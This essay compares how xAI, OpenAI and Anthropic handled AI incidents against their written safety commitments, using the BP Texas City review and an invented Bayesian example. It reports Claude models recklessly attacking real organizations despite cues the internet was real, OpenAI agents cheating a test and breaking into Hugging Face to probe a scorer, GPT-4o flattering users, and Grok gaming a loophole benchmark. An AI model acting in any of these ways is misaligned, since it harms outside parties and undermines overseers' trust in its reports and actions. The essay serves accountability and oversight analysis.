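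A partner company built the environments for all these tests. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began and disclosed the three cases a week later.

Anthropic was the slowest to detect its incidents. The earliest of the three cases dated from April, and the two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. The office of US Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems "would ever have caught these incidents". In August, Anthropic found another case, from January, that its first search had missed and that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

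In July, Anthropic initially said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, reasoning that Claude had believed it was attacking a simulation. It withdrew that claim in a longer assessment, after its researchers restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from various points in the record and changed the evidence it was given. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

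Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and read the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

In May, reporters treated Grok's statements about itself as clues, and xAI called the July failure independent of the language model. Anthropic also started with an explanation that favored its model, but it then tested the explanation, reported that it was at least partly wrong, and published the full record of the worst case so that others could check. xAI says it ran comparable experiments on Grok's instructions, but it has not released the results.

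### The incidents side by side

In the table below, time to detection runs from the start of the misbehavior until the company noticed it, and time to disclosure runs from then until the company explained it in public.

| Incident | Immediate cause | Time to detection | Who found it | Time to disclosure | Depth of the post-mortem | Outside investigation | What the company paused or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
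| Grok, May 2025 | Unauthorized prompt edit, according to xAI | Unclear; users noticed the same day | Users | A little over a day after users noticed | Short statement without the text of the edit | None known | Reversed the edit; promised published prompts, stricter review and a monitoring team |
| Grok, July 2025 | Old instructions restored by accident, according to xAI | Under 13 hours | Users, then staff | Three to four days | Thread identifying three instructions, without test results | None known | Switched off the reply bot; removed the instructions; added checks |
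| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Training changes that together rewarded flattery | Two to three days | OpenAI, partly from user feedback | About three days; fuller account after five | Long account of the training, the tests and the decision to release | None known | Restored the old version; made behavior problems a reason to block a release |
| OpenAI agents, 2026 | Agents cheating on a test without full safeguards | Eight days from the start of the attack; missed signs from late May | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Two days; full report after five weeks | 37-page technical report | METR and Redwood Research, 91 pages | Paused some training; extended monitoring |
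| Claude models, 2026 | Tests mistakenly connected to the internet, and reckless models | About three months for the April case, seven for the January one | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | A week for the first three cases | Two reports, with experiments and one full record | METR, initially for eight weeks | Paused cybersecurity tests and some training; added real-time blocking |

The page counts for the OpenAI incident come from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The details of Anthropic's pauses, including a halt of several weeks to some higher-risk training, come from the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

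xAI does well on speed and badly on almost everything that came afterwards. Its speed deserves a discount, though, because Grok's users did most of the detecting. Nor could xAI have kept the posts secret. For the Grok incidents, "disclosure" can only mean explaining something that everyone had already seen.

### Fuller documents, serious failures

The last two rows of the table are evidence that good safety documents don't reliably prevent serious failures. OpenAI and Anthropic had published far more than xAI about their tests and policies, but their models still attacked real organizations.

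OpenAI and Anthropic had each documented the relevant concern before their failures but didn't test for it adequately before release. OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but none of its release tests checked for it. Anthropic had described milder forms of recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier model cards, but it says its audits before release gave no warning of how severe the problem was. xAI's failure in 2025 was more basic because its safety framework didn't address the kind of behavior that went wrong.

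Having a written safeguard doesn't guarantee that it is running, either. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not cover contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself in August 2026. The failure is striking because Anthropic puts so much weight on such filters. No similar lapse in xAI's filters has come to light, although outsiders would have little chance of noticing one.

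After their failures, however, OpenAI and Anthropic published longer explanations than xAI did, let in outside investigators and stopped some of their own work. xAI's only such step in 2025 was switching off the reply bot.

Some of that difference comes from timing and circumstances. OpenAI doesn't seem to have invited outside investigators to study the GPT-4o update either, so in 2025 the two companies differed mainly in the quality of their explanations. By July 2026 OpenAI had damaged another company, which announced the attack first, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet. The fairer comparison for 2026 is with xAI's handling of Grok's sexualized images. xAI took 16 days to make its main correction, and the outside scrutiny came from regulators and attorneys general it had not invited. On that comparison, the gap between the companies looks wider than in 2025.

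### How independent were the investigators?

OpenAI made a real but limited concession in allowing the METR investigation. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and read transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. METR took no payment, though it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the scope of METR's report, leaving out the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions.

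Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote, perhaps the most candid part of the report, that they knew harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* complained that OpenAI had demanded "extremely restrictive terms" and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The complaint about the terms is fair.

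But the investigators did revise OpenAI's explanation of the attack. OpenAI had said in July that its models attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many already had answers they had obtained by cheating, and they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got them. A company has less reason to keep looking once it has a plausible explanation, and outsiders who can read the records may notice that the explanation doesn't fit them.

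According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should identify the models and safeguards in use, trace the misbehavior to particular training if possible, and judge whether the planned remedies would work. The investigation at OpenAI fell short because the remedies were outside its scope. xAI's July post-mortem falls much further short, because it explains the instructions Grok received but doesn't name the model or describe how it was trained.

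Outside investigators have since obtained better terms. METR staff wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under an older agreement. The review discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although the company made no redactions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk staff, and let METR publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Even the weaker arrangement at OpenAI would have been enough to settle most of the open questions about Grok.

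### What distorts the comparison

Musk's fame must bring Grok some extra coverage, though it is hard to say how much. Other companies' failures also get plenty of attention. Willison called the GPT-4o problem "a big story" and had already heard from several journalists. The Next Web considered the lapse in Anthropic's filters the most serious item in the company's August report, but most coverage led with a revised estimate of another risk. The number of headlines is therefore a poor guide to how bad a failure was, but the Grok posts were real regardless of how much coverage they received.

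Grok also has far fewer users than ChatGPT. People called on Grok in roughly four million posts a week on X in autumn 2025, far fewer than the number of people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. If failures occurred at random in individual conversations, OpenAI should have had many more than xAI, and Grok's record would look terrible.

The failures at OpenAI and xAI came from changes that reached everyone at once, so counting them per update makes more sense than counting them per user. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and had to reverse at least one. xAI had trouble with Grok's instructions in February, May and July 2025, but nobody outside the company knows how many changes it made in that time. User numbers matter more when comparing harm, because a flattering ChatGPT could reach far more people than Grok's reply bot. OpenAI also acknowledged that many people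 were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

Grok replies publicly on X, so its rare faults are much easier to see than those in ChatGPT's private chats. People noticed ChatGPT's flattery because it was widespread. If it had affected one chat in a thousand, users might have dismissed it as an odd answer. The same rate on X would have put hundreds of bad posts a day in public view. This visibility biases the evidence and probably explains some of Grok's bad reputation, but it is also part of the harm, and xAI chose to publish the replies.

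Companies find more failures when they search for them, and this is the hardest distortion to correct when comparing their records. After its first four cases, Anthropic ran an automated scan over about 481 million records and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found nothing else as severe. A company that never ran such a search could have a cleaner public record even if its incidents were worse.

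Even so, companies aren't always the first to reveal such failures. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes a further set of unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. One Claude model sent police a false tip about a murder, and others submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Anthropic considered these cases less serious than the earlier ones and didn't name the government bodies involved, at the request of those affected. The Philadelphia police identified themselves in a press release. The Trump administration then told AI companies to notify the victims of such incidents and fix the problems. That instruction helps when a company already knows what its models have done, but it doesn't give companies a reason to look for incidents they don't know about.

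## How much should misbehavior count against written commitments?

How many incidents are known at a company depends partly on how hard anyone has looked for them, and its safety documents contain only what it chose to write. Neither is enough to establish whether xAI is careful, and the weight each deserves depends on the question being asked. A parent deciding whether to let a teenager use Grok mainly needs to know whether it behaves well. A business that builds Grok into its own software also needs to know whether xAI controls its releases, because a version that works today could change overnight. A government worried about biological weapons needs to know whether xAI would contain catastrophic risks, including those from models it hasn't built yet.

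The same incident can be strong evidence on one of these questions and weak evidence on another. The unauthorized edit of May 2025 apparently spoiled Grok's replies for less than a day, and most users could have ignored it. It reflects much worse on xAI's release controls, because the company admitted that someone had bypassed its review. It reveals little about whether Grok would help someone make a nerve agent. By contrast, xAI released the image-editing tool on purpose, so its controls may have let through exactly what managers had approved, and the product still behaved terribly.

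Outsiders can judge a product's behavior by testing it, without relying on xAI's promises. In Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), testers rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable". Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI systems for safety, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that covers 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of cases on a test of whether models exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer's models can do badly on one measure of behavior and well on another. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than Grok, at 62.8%, but two other Gemini models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in a text.

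Outsiders can't directly test xAI's release controls, because that would mean trying to push an unreviewed prompt into service. They have to infer how good those controls are from incidents, documents and what staff say. They can only partly test xAI's safeguards against catastrophic harm. They can probe the current model's filters and refusals, but they can't observe what xAI would do if a future model turned out to be too dangerous to release.

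### Why conduct should count heavily

A promise to be careful is easy to publish. A company with excellent controls will publish a safety framework, and so will one with poor controls if its customers, investors or regulators expect it. The framework therefore does little to distinguish them. Economists call an action a costly signal if it is much easier for those who have some quality than for those who only claim it. Letting outside investigators read internal records and publish their findings without the company's approval is a costly signal, because a company with bad records has more to lose.

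The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which xAI and five other companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a recent example of a promise that was easy to make. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists its four voluntary commitments. Companies should monitor their models with internal controls, have a team oversee those controls, let an outside party assess them, and give the results to an independent committee of the board. According to the Center's newsletter, these don't seem to go much further than what leading companies had already promised. Appointing an outside assessor with real access would be harder for xAI than signing the accord and would be much better evidence of its safety practice, especially since no outside investigation of Grok's 2025 incidents is known.

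There are also specific reasons to discount what xAI's leaders say. When xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, Fortune pointed out that Musk had warned for years about the dangers of AI.

An incident is harder to stage than a written commitment. The faulty update of July 2025 tested xAI's release checks, monitoring and candor within a few days and without notice. A framework describes these separately and under hypothetical conditions, so it can't show whether they work together in an emergency. Counting conduct heavily also helps xAI in some respects, because the company switched off the whole reply bot and published a fairly detailed explanation within days.

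Written commitments are still useful because they give outsiders a standard, as the MASK limit did for Grok Code Fast 1. A false promise is also riskier to make when outsiders can check it or a court can enforce it. xAI's June 2026 framework has no numerical limits, so by that measure it is a weaker signal about releases than the August 2025 version.

### Why a few bad days can mislead

Two text incidents in eight weeks are a small sample, and a company with reasonable controls could have been unlucky. People also remember the most shocking posts, and in hindsight any gap in a company's procedures looks obvious.

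Grok's failures are easier to see than a private chatbot's, which distorts comparisons between companies. The July posts are still just as informative about xAI itself, because the public would have seen them whether xAI's controls were good or bad. The number of opportunities for failure matters more than visibility here, because a company that often changes its prompts, and whose bot answers hundreds of thousands of posts a day, will probably have an incident eventually, even with good controls.

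Counting incidents heavily can also penalize a company for searching its own records, as Anthropic did. It makes sense to count an incident for less when the company found it and reported it voluntarily. This doesn't apply to Grok's 2025 incidents, since users noticed both first.

A more basic objection is that the MechaHitler posts may be weak evidence about how xAI handles catastrophic risk. Training a model not to copy a neo-Nazi's tone is partly different from training it not to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and xAI also has a separate filter for requests about weapons. If xAI cares a great deal about preventing mass deaths but hardly at all about slurs, its failure to prevent the posts is evidence of its priorities about speech, but not much evidence of its competence with biological risks.

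### What injury rates could not show at BP

The oil industry has had to consider whether small failures predict large ones. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an independent review of its safety culture. The 11-member BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former US Secretary of State James Baker, spent about a year examining BP's five US refineries. It visited sites, interviewed managers and workers, ran a survey and had technical consultants review the plants.

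The panel distinguished between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety is about slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety is about preventing leaks, excess pressure, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once. Before the explosion, BP had mainly used injury rates to measure process safety. The panel concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted" improving rates as a sign that its processes were acceptably safe. It added that BP was not the only company to do this.

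This finding seems at first to help xAI. An offensive post is like a worker slipping on wet stairs, while the safeguards against weapons misuse are like the valves that keep a tower from bursting. The panel criticized only the inference from few injuries to safe processes, but its reason was that the two kinds of accident have different causes. By the same reasoning, a high injury rate wouldn't have shown that BP's valves were about to fail.

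But the Baker Panel also wanted BP to learn about explosion risks from near misses, overdue inspections and problems that auditors kept finding. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2005) had already found an example at Texas City, where pressure-relief valves had probably opened during several earlier startups of the tower involved in the disaster. These abnormal startups didn't lead to near-miss investigations or a review of the tower's design.

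Those startups were informative because they involved the same equipment as the later explosion, however little harm they did. Grok's 2025 posts look like slips if we judge them by the harm they did, but how they came about makes them look more like near misses. The panel listed "management of change" among the parts of process safety. In a refinery, this means checking alterations to equipment or procedures before anyone relies on them. Software teams call it change control. In May 2025 somebody bypassed xAI's check on a change, and in July an ordinary update accidentally restored old text.

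How much the incidents matter for catastrophic risk depends on where xAI keeps its safeguards. Grok 4's refusals depended partly on its prompt, so a bad prompt change could have weakened its protection against dangerous requests as well as its politeness. Safeguards trained into the weights are harder to undo by accident. A filter is separate from the prompt, but a badly reviewed change could still switch it off. The incidents are therefore some evidence about xAI's safeguards against catastrophic risk, but much stronger evidence about its release controls.

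Two of the panel's other findings apply fairly well to xAI. The panel took repeated audit findings at the refineries as a sign that BP was not correcting root causes, and it said that BP hadn't fully applied the lessons of the 2000 accidents at Grangemouth, Scotland. Similarly, three of xAI's failures in 2025 involved Grok's instructions. The panel also warned against taking comfort from quiet periods. Frank Bowman, a panel member who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, repeated this warning to Congress in *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. “Skip” Bowman* (2007), quoting the panel's view that time without an accident "is not necessarily an indication that all is well". Grok seems to have had no text failure on the scale of July 2025 since then, which is good news but weaker evidence than a description of the new checks would be.

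BP also had a written commitment to a goal of "no accidents, no harm to people", but the panel found that BP's system did not turn such expectations into measurable criteria. In its final report, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed the disaster on deficiencies at all levels of the company. Neither body treated the goal as evidence that BP was safe. Both could draw much stronger conclusions than a critic of xAI can, because they had access to BP's plants, staff and records.

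### A worked example

Bayes' rule combines such evidence using likelihood ratios, which measure how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Here the hypotheses are that xAI's release controls are sound and that they aren't. All the numbers below are invented to illustrate the method and don't measure anything about xAI.

Suppose we start with even odds that xAI's controls are sound. xAI has published a safety framework. If 90% of companies with sound controls publish one, and 60% of companies with unsound controls do too, the odds rise to 90 to 60, or 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60%.

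If a company with unsound controls has a 20% chance per year of an incident like the one in May 2025, and a company with sound controls has a 5% chance, the incident is four times as likely when controls are unsound. Dividing the odds that xAI's controls are sound by 4 gives 0.375 to 1.

The July incident should count for less than another factor of 4 because it shares causes with the one in May. xAI wanted provocative answers, it could change Grok's instructions very quickly, and Grok was answering strangers in public. Someone who knew this after May would have expected further trouble under either hypothesis, so the July incident was less informative. Dividing the odds by 2 gives 0.1875 to 1, a probability of about 16%. Wrongly treating the incidents as independent and dividing by 4 again would have given 9%.

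The table repeats the calculation with weaker ratios and then for a different hypothesis, that xAI's safeguards against catastrophic risks are sound:

| | Release controls | Release controls, weaker ratios | Catastrophic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Published framework | × 1.5 | × 1.5 | × 1.5 |
| May 2025 incident | ÷ 4 | ÷ 2 | ÷ 1.5 |
| July 2025 incident | ÷ 2 | ÷ 1.5 | ÷ 1.2 |
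| Final odds | 0.19 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.83 to 1 |
| Probability that they are sound | 16% | 33% | 45% |
| The same without the framework | 11% | 25% | 36% |

The weaker ratios fit the view that well-run companies have such incidents too. One argument for them is that a company has many chances to fail. If it has five separate chances a year, each with the probabilities above, the chance of at least one incident is about 67% with unsound controls and about 23% with sound ones, so the ratio falls from 4 to about 3. Another argument is that OpenAI and Anthropic have also had serious failures. But this could mean either that incidents are common even with sound controls or that few AI companies have sound controls, and we can't tell which by counting incidents.

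The details of an incident are more useful than the number of incidents. xAI said that someone circumvented its review process in May. This is close to a direct observation of a control failing, which supports a ratio nearer to 4. In July, old code became active again by accident. That is a more ordinary software fault, so there is a better case for a weak ratio, although the slow detection supports a higher one.

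As evidence about catastrophic safeguards, the incidents only slightly outweigh the framework, and the resulting estimate of 45% is close to our starting one. People mainly worried about biological weapons therefore have little reason to spend much time on the MechaHitler incident. A single good red-teaming report on xAI's filters would change their estimate more than both incidents together.

This method shows specifically where people disagree about xAI's release controls, but it can't settle whether the controls are sound, because anyone can choose different inputs. A defender of xAI who is 60% confident that the controls are sound after both incidents has to claim either that the incidents were no more likely at a badly run company than at a well-run one, or that there was strong evidence in xAI's favor beforehand.

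### What a broken promise adds

Here, the framework counts as a written commitment and the incidents as conduct. A broken promise belongs to both kinds of evidence, because the company's later conduct can be compared with what it wrote.

Continuing with the invented numbers, suppose a company with sound controls breaks its published framework 10% of the time and one with unsound controls breaks it 40% of the time. The chance of publishing a framework and then breaking it is 9% for a sound company (10% of 90%) and 24% for an unsound one (40% of 60%). This outcome is about 2.7 times as likely at the unsound company, so we should divide the odds that the company is sound by 2.7 instead of multiplying them by 1.5. The chance of publishing a framework and keeping to it is 81% for a sound company and 36% for an unsound one, so that outcome multiplies the odds by 2.25. When we don't yet know whether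 a company will keep to its framework, the factor of 1.5 lies between these two, which is why publication alone deserves only modest credit.

A breach of the framework would lower the final figure in the table's first column from 16% to about 4%, and in the second from 33% to 11%. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because the breach and the incidents may have the same causes.

Publishing no framework is also evidence against a company. In the example, only 10% of sound companies publish none, compared with 40% of unsound ones, so publishing none divides the odds that a company is sound by 4. That lowers the odds more than publishing a framework and breaking it does. Other numbers could reverse this order, but if a judge counts silence as evidence, companies can't easily gain by promising nothing, even though they then have no promises to break.

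A breach can also be clearer evidence of a company's safety practice than an incident. A hostile user or a rare bug can make a chatbot post something vile, but neither could have made xAI stop updating its published prompts in November 2025. The visibility problem doesn't apply to this lapse either, because anyone can see the date of the last update on GitHub. But failing to update a repository is fairly minor. Exceeding the MASK limit within a week of publishing it is more serious, since xAI had made that limit a condition for releasing a model.

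When a company publishes commitments and then ignores them, its later commitments should count for less. This applies to companies besides xAI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the world's largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models became more powerful. Rewriting a promise openly is better than breaking it quietly, but a promise that a company can rewrite whenever it becomes inconvenient is weak evidence of its safety practice.

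### How the ratings treat incidents

The most prominent rating of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now counts incidents. In July 2026 it gave xAI an F, with a score of 0.65 on a scale where an A is worth 4. xAI ranked seventh of nine companies, ahead of DeepSeek and Mistral. Anthropic ranked first with 2.66, a C+.

To produce these grades, the Institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, and a panel of seven outside experts graded the companies. Each expert graded the domains in their own field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain and then averaged the domains. xAI's grades were as follows:

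| Domain | xAI's grade |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D- |
| Current harms | F |
| Safety frameworks | D |
| Existential safety | F |
| Governance and accountability | F |
| Information sharing | D |

This edition was the first with an indicator for major safety incidents and the company's response to them. The indicator is one of nine under current harms, most of which cover benchmark results and technical protections. The reviewers' comments that the Institute quotes about xAI's failing grade in this domain concern the sexualized images and don't mention MechaHitler or South Africa. The reviewers seem to have focused on the newest and largest failure instead of the older ones.

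The grading design limits how much an incident can matter. An expert could let incidents decide the whole grade for current harms, but that domain is only a sixth of the total. If xAI had earned a C there instead of a zero, its overall score would have risen to about 0.98. That would have moved it out of the failing group and into fifth place, still well behind fourth-place Meta at 1.32.

The dates don't support blaming the new indicator for xAI's fall. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave xAI a D overall, with 1.23 points, and a D+ for current harms. The winter edition that December lowered current harms to an F, but xAI's overall score only fell to 1.17. Most of the later drop to 0.65 must therefore have come from other domains. In 2026 the reviewers complained that xAI had no defined decision-making authority and no body for advice, audit or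 oversight, which in their view made its thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI also failed to return the Institute's survey, for the first time since the index began.

xAI's best grades, both of them D, were for its safety framework and for information sharing, which depend largely on what a company publishes or signs. The Future of Life Institute itself warns against relying on such material. It found that public messages from the leaders of xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind diverged from their companies' conduct, and it called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". But it also acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. An index built mostly from public documents can't fully take its own advice.

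An incident can indirectly raise a company's rating if the company gets credit for its remedy. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI credit for publishing its prompts, a remedy xAI had adopted after incidents. Good remedies should count, so the credit is reasonable as long as xAI keeps publishing its prompts, but raters have to check later whether the remedy is still in place.

The 2026 index used evidence up to 3 June, so it doesn't cover the Hugging Face attack or Anthropic's disclosures. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two top-ranked companies, had their worst known incidents just after the experts received the evidence. If reviewers treat incidents consistently, the next edition should lower both companies' grades for current harms, perhaps with some credit for how they responded.

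SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, looks mainly at policies and procedures. *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024), an article in *TIME*, reports that xAI came last of six companies in SaferAI's first ratings, published in October 2024, with 0 out of 5. SaferAI had examined how the companies looked for flaws in their models and how they planned to identify and reduce risks. xAI hadn't yet published a framework. In 2025, after the draft framework had appeared, SaferAI gave xAI 18%, compared with 35% for Anthropic, the highest scorer. The two rounds used different scales, but better behavior by Grok can't explain the improvement.

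This is a sensible way to rate documents, as long as nobody mistakes it for a safety rating. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators in its own index but leaves the scoring to its reviewers. The Baker Panel found a similar limitation in BP's audits, which mainly verified that the required management systems were in place. BP does not seem to have used the audits to check whether those systems were keeping its operations safe.

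The panel's report also describes how BP staff combined figures as reports moved up through management, which hid the results for individual refineries. A single letter grade for xAI similarly hides detail by combining the behavior of an image tool with the company's whistleblowing policy and its plans for superhuman AI. A government buying office software and a government worried about pandemics would both learn more from the separate grades.

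### Should federal agencies have suspended Grok?

Early in 2026, after the image incident, a lawyer at the consumer group Public Citizen argued that the US government should stop using Grok until xAI could prove it was safe. The argument, in Branch's *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, is based on rules the government had already set for itself. Federal agencies must assess an AI system's risks before they use it, document how they reduce them, and keep checking afterwards. If new evidence after approval reveals a risk that an agency can't adequately reduce, the agency is expected to suspend or drop the system.

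Branch then argues that the failure was foreseeable. More than 30 organizations had warned the White House about Grok months earlier. In February 2025 Musk had publicly invited users to post their "best unhinged NSFW Grok post", and after the MechaHitler posts he admitted that Grok had been too compliant. Branch considers a harm that people have predicted and documented to be a failure of governance rather than an accident.

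Branch's best argument concerns xAI's assurances. The company said it had introduced new safeguards, but independent tests found that Grok's website and app still produced sexualized images. Either xAI hadn't fixed the problem, in which case its assurances deserve little trust, or it had fixed only part of it, in which case its standards are too low for government work. An agency deciding whether to buy Grok needs evidence rather than assurances, and Branch points out that xAI had no robust safety testing that outsiders could verify.

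Branch presents suspension as routine risk management, which is easier to defend than a verdict on xAI because a pause is reversible and needs less proof. Suppose that continuing to use an unsound system would do an agency five times as much harm as needlessly pausing a sound one. The agency should then pause whenever it thinks the chance that the system is sound is below five in six, or about 83%. Every result in the worked example is below that, including the 45% for catastrophic-risk safeguards. So is the 60% from before either incident, when the only evidence was a published framework. On these numbers, an agency should have asked xAI for better evidence before it started using Grok, and the incidents made that need clearer.

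One weakness of Branch's essay is that it relies mainly on evidence about an image tool in a consumer product, without showing that federal employees had access to that tool or that Grok had mishandled government data. It also quotes "leading experts" who called xAI "reckless" and "completely irresponsible" without mentioning that they worked for xAI's competitors. Branch says that a system can't count as controlled if users can predictably bypass its safeguards in high-risk situations. Taken literally, this standard would rule out most language models. His case would be stronger if it relied on the ordinary requests that Grok granted without any bypassing.

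When Branch wrote, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had just announced that Grok would be used inside the Defense Department's networks, as part of a plan to put leading AI models on both unclassified and classified networks. For an agency that handles military data, a supplier's control over changes to its own system matters more than whether its chatbot is polite. The prompt incidents of 2025, which Branch mentions only in passing, are therefore more relevant to his argument than the images.

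Branch anticipates the objection that it is unfair to single out Grok when all language models have flaws. He replies that "governance is not comparative in that sense", because risks elsewhere don't excuse failures here. He is right about whether Grok meets the government's standard, but his reply is less helpful to an agency choosing a replacement, since the obvious options come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Six months later, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. Under the rules Branch cites, agencies would have had to reassess those models too.
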